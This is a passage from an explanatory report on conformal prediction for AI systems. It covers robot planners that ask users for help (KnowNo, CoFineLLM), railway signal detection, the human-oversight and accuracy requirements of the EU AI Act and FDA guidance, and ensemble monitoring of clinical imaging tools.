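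| Experiment | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

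Asking for help made the plans much more reliable. But the food-sorting robot asked at least once in 46 of its 50 trials, so a person had to stay nearby almost all the time. With Simple Set, it asked in all 50, which makes little difference to someone who has to be available anyway. The drop in the share of steps where it asked for help, from 72% with Simple Set to 58%, is more useful because it means fewer interruptions.

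The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although its target was 85%. It chose the right plan often enough but could not always carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot can perform the chosen action, that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and that the user answers faithfully. If the camera misidentified a metal bowl as plastic, the second assumption would fail, and the prediction set would not show the error.

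With a weaker language model, the method asked for help more often but did not fail more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. Its plans were still correct on 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it would have asked for help on 86% of them.

These help rates are a poor guide to household use because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous and used language models that are now several generations old. A current model would probably need help less often with instructions that are merely hard to understand, but no model can reliably predict an unstated preference.

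### Later work on robot planning

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduce the number of questions by accounting for prediction sets when they train the language model. During training, the method regularly recomputes the threshold probability an action needs to enter the set. If the set contains both the correct action and a wrong one, the method adds a penalty that grows with the wrong action's probability. For example, if the threshold is 0.20 and the most probable wrong action has a probability of 0.35, the penalty is proportional to the difference, 0.15. If the correct action is missing from the set, this penalty is close to zero, and ordinary training first pushes the model towards the right answer.

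Wang and colleagues tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, on 400 simulated missions, such as picking up a yellow ball in a grid of cells. The model chose among six actions at each step. The table compares their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same missions, with results averaged over three runs.

| Target | Steps with help, ordinary | Steps with help, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, ordinary | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
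|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model kept all six actions in its prediction set at every step, so it needed help every time. CoFineLLM added a large further gain at lower targets but almost none at 96%. At the 95% target, the robot asked for help at fewer than one step in ten, but half of the missions still involved at least one request.

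Success rates were well above the targets. For example, 97% of CoFineLLM's missions succeeded against a target of 85%. This may be because several routes can complete a mission, but only one counts as correct in the calibration data. If so, the robot asks for help more often than it needs to in order to meet the target.

The researchers also tested 80 missions in a new setting with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating. CoFineLLM asked for help at 6% of steps and succeeded in 98.1% of missions, compared with 11.7% and 95.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is encouraging because the guarantee did not cover the new setting, but the missions may have been easier because the grid had 15 cells instead of 36. A small wheeled robot with an arm then demonstrated the plans in a miniature street.

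*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into logical formulas that a robot can follow, and it consults a second language model before asking the user for help. When the first model's prediction set has several options, the second model builds its own set, and the system keeps only the options in both. It asks the user only if more than one is left. This reduces the number of questions but can make the system miss the right option more often. If each model's sets omit the right option 5% of the time, the overlap could omit it up to 10% of the time, so both models need stricter targets to keep the same guarantee.

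Some newer methods examine why a planner is uncertain. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones. The distinction matters because a user can easily say which bowl they meant, but may not be able to tell the robot how to free a jammed drawer. The survey also covers planners that revise their plans against explicit assumptions, and web agents that combine uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about the whole task.

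*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as a way to limit the risk of failure when there is no independent way to check each action. A robot can test a plan in a simulator first, but the test guarantees nothing about the real world until someone has measured the simulator's errors. The simulator also can't show which bowl the user meant.

### Railway signals

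*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to images taken from a train driver's viewpoint. The team includes researchers from the French railway company SNCF and the technology company Thales. A detector draws a box around each signal, and the conformal step enlarges the box so that it contains the signal with a chosen probability. For example, if the boxes need an extra 6 pixels on each side to contain 90% of the calibration signals, adding 6 pixels to each side of every new box should enclose about 90% of new signals.

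Andéol and colleagues use conformal prediction to produce a larger box instead of a list of classes, and the correction does not itself flag inputs for human review. A larger box also cannot recover a signal that the detector missed entirely, which is probably more dangerous than drawing the box too small. They used an exploratory dataset and call the work a first step towards trustworthy models.

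A follow-up, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), adds conformal risk control, which limits the average size of a chosen kind of error. With ordinary coverage, a box that cuts off 2% of a signal counts as a miss, just like one that cuts off half. Conformal risk control can instead limit the average share of the signal that falls outside the box. A brief search for successors found no evidence of later use on working trains.

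### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15) for high-risk systems, but neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

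Many robots will follow a separate route because the same regulation removes machinery from the part of Annex I to which the full high-risk rules apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add those requirements to the EU's machinery regulation.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. The article does not require prediction sets or guaranteed coverage, and it generally does not require a person to check every output.

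Article 14 requires that people be able to override the output in any particular situation. That seems hard to reconcile with forcing reviewers to choose from the prediction set, although this design was more accurate in the experiments described earlier. A high-risk system would probably need to let reviewers enter an answer outside the set. Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm each remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Where that rule applies, a match would need review even if the set contained only one name.

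Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or "accuracy" numerically. Providers must declare in the instructions the accuracy levels and the metrics they used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*.

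Article 15 does not require a coverage guarantee either, but a provider could presumably declare coverage as one of its metrics. Buyers would also need the review rate and the error rate among accepted inputs for each class, which they cannot work out from coverage.

### What US guidance recommends

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what companies should submit when they want to sell a medical device that uses AI. It is not binding and is marked as not for implementation. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its lower-priority B-list.

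The draft recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates and results for important patient groups. It also says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps reviewers interpret them, and suggests repeated measurements as one way to quantify that uncertainty. Its recommendations on labelling, validation and monitoring do not include a coverage guarantee.

A confidence interval for a device's sensitivity shows how precisely a trial measured the device's average performance. If the device finds 90 of 100 cancers, for example, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. Unlike a prediction set, this interval doesn't help a radiologist decide which individual scans need a second look.

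For devices that help people make decisions, the FDA recommends in draft guidance considering the performance of the person and the device together. In medical imaging, this usually means comparing readers with and without the device. A company selling a system that flags scans would therefore need to show more than coverage, because coverage does not measure how readers use the flags. The FDA also suggests using test data from sites not used for development, such as at least three different US sites.

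After a device goes on sale, its maker should generally have a plan to monitor its performance and respond to changes. The draft warns that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated and has little human involvement. This concern applies to releasing scans without review.

The closest the research literature comes to requiring uncertainty for each case is FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare. According to *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, the guideline explicitly calls for calibrated uncertainty outputs. Prediction sets can provide these, as can well-calibrated probabilities.

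### Monitoring a model with other models

In the Stanford policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals need to monitor AI tools while they are in use. About 76% of FDA-authorised AI devices are for radiology, but most monitoring there relies on staff labelling a few past cases by hand. Doctors often have to judge for themselves which outputs to trust. Many methods for estimating uncertainty don't help because they need the model's training data or internal values, which commercial vendors rarely provide.

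The brief proposes an Ensemble Monitoring Model to check a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain. It needs nothing from the tool except its final answer. Five other models, each with a different design, examine the same scan, and the system reports how many agree with the tool. Depending on the level of agreement, a radiologist can accept the tool's answer, look more closely or ask for a second opinion.

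In a test on nearly 3,000 head scans, alerts improved accuracy when a commercial tool reported bleeding, and the benefit outweighed the false alarms at every prevalence tested. When the tool reported no bleeding, alerts helped modestly if bleeding was common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit if it was rare.

When a tool makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the alerts about its answers are false. Suppose the tool labels 1,000 scans negative, and an alert catches 60% of its mistakes but also flags 10% of its correct answers. If 100 of the negatives are wrong, the radiologist gets 60 useful alerts and 90 false ones. If only ten are wrong, the radiologist gets six useful alerts and 99 false ones. Flags from prediction sets have the same problem when a system screens healthy people.

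The ensemble offers no coverage guarantee, but unlike a conformal cut-off on the tool's own score, it can monitor a tool that outputs only "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The two methods could also be combined by using the number of disagreeing models as the nonconformity score. With five models, that score has only six possible values, so many scans would tie and the sets would be larger than necessary.

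Agreement between models can also be misleading if they share weaknesses. Fang and colleagues found that the ensemble's errors usually involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult. Its performance also differed by gender, age and race. A hospital would need labelled scans to train the five models, and would have to repeat this for every other condition it wanted to monitor. The benefit of extra training data levelled off after about a quarter of the full dataset, so a hospital may be able to label fewer scans than that dataset contains.

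Fang and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment. The brief suggests that an independent body may need to oversee this, because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work. For radiology, it proposes the American College of Radiology, which is already developing an accreditation process for AI tools.
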